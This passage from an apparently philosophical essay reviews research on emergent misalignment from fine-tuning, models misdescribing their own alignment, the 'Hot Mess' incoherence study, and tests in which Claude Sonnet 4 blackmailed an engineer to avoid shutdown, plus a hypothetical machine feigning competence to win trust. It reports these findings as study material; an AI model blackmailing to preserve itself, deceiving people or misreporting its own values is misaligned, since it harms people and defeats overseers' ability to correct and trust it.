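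The flawed code alone does not explain this, because the model did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a related explanation, that the training brings out a character the model could already imitate. Blocking a pattern of internal activity during the training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding that pattern to a copy without this training produced it.

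It is fairly easy to turn a helpful model into one that sometimes sounds like a villain, but the model does not become a coherent villain. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Only 6 per cent of answers were misaligned on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can differ substantially in which of eight kinds of bad behaviour they show.

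Caligula also knows what he values, but some of these models misdescribe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad examples and asked each copy whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The copies trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned one at least 96 per cent of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet each of these three copies' worst answer out of ten was harmful on 65, 97 and 92 per cent of questions respectively.

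*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), by contrast, reports a correlation of 0.90 across 15 models between the harmful intentions the models reported and how harmful their answers were. The 15 included ordinary models and models retrained to behave well, so the correlation partly reflects the large difference between good models and bad ones, and does not show that every misaligned model describes itself correctly.

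### Wrong goals or erratic mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that always answers B has only bias, while one whose wrong answers are scattered among B, C and D also has variance. The researchers defined *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, so the model that always answers B has an incoherence of 0.

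The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Larger models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a hostile goal consistently.

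The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure is a poor guide to danger. It classes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost completely incoherent, though the model hardly ever goes wrong, and a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent. In the comments, the researchers agreed that they had overstated some implications and had measured only how consistent errors are from one attempt to the next. They still thought it would be reassuring if a powerful model's failures were mostly variance, because the model would then be unlikely to pursue the same bad goal every time.

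That seems right about failures of the kind they measured. But a machine like Caligula might answer science questions correctly to gain people's trust, and its hostility would then not show up as an error. The researchers also point out that their tasks had clear and suitable objectives. If developers accidentally trained a model towards a bad objective, greater capability could make it pursue that objective more consistently. The results are some evidence against the idea that capable models drift towards a hostile goal by themselves, but not against the idea that one could be trained to have such a goal.

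### Teaching a model why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts by Anthropic's researchers to make models behave better. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. It took the unethical option in 22 per cent of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to act unethically in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its choice in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

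In a smaller set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set still matched the results of a set of temptation examples 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

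The researchers changed the model by training it on text that favoured good behaviour, rather than presenting arguments to a model with fixed values and leaving it to draw the conclusion. This is closer to the conversion that McDowell describes than to deliberation from existing motives. The result therefore may not show, as a Kantian or a realist might think, that capable machines respond to good reasons once they understand them.

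The models' behaviour also depended on the part they were playing, whereas Caligula's desire for people to suffer would not. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name.

A better test of the further premise would be to train copies of a model on equally careful arguments for kindness and for cruelty. The original model should have no safety training, since that might explain any resistance to cruelty. If the arguments for cruelty worked just as well, the success of *Teaching Claude Why* would not support the idea that reason favours morality. The experiments with insecure code already give some grounds for doubt, because 6,000 bad examples made a model behave worse without giving it any argument.
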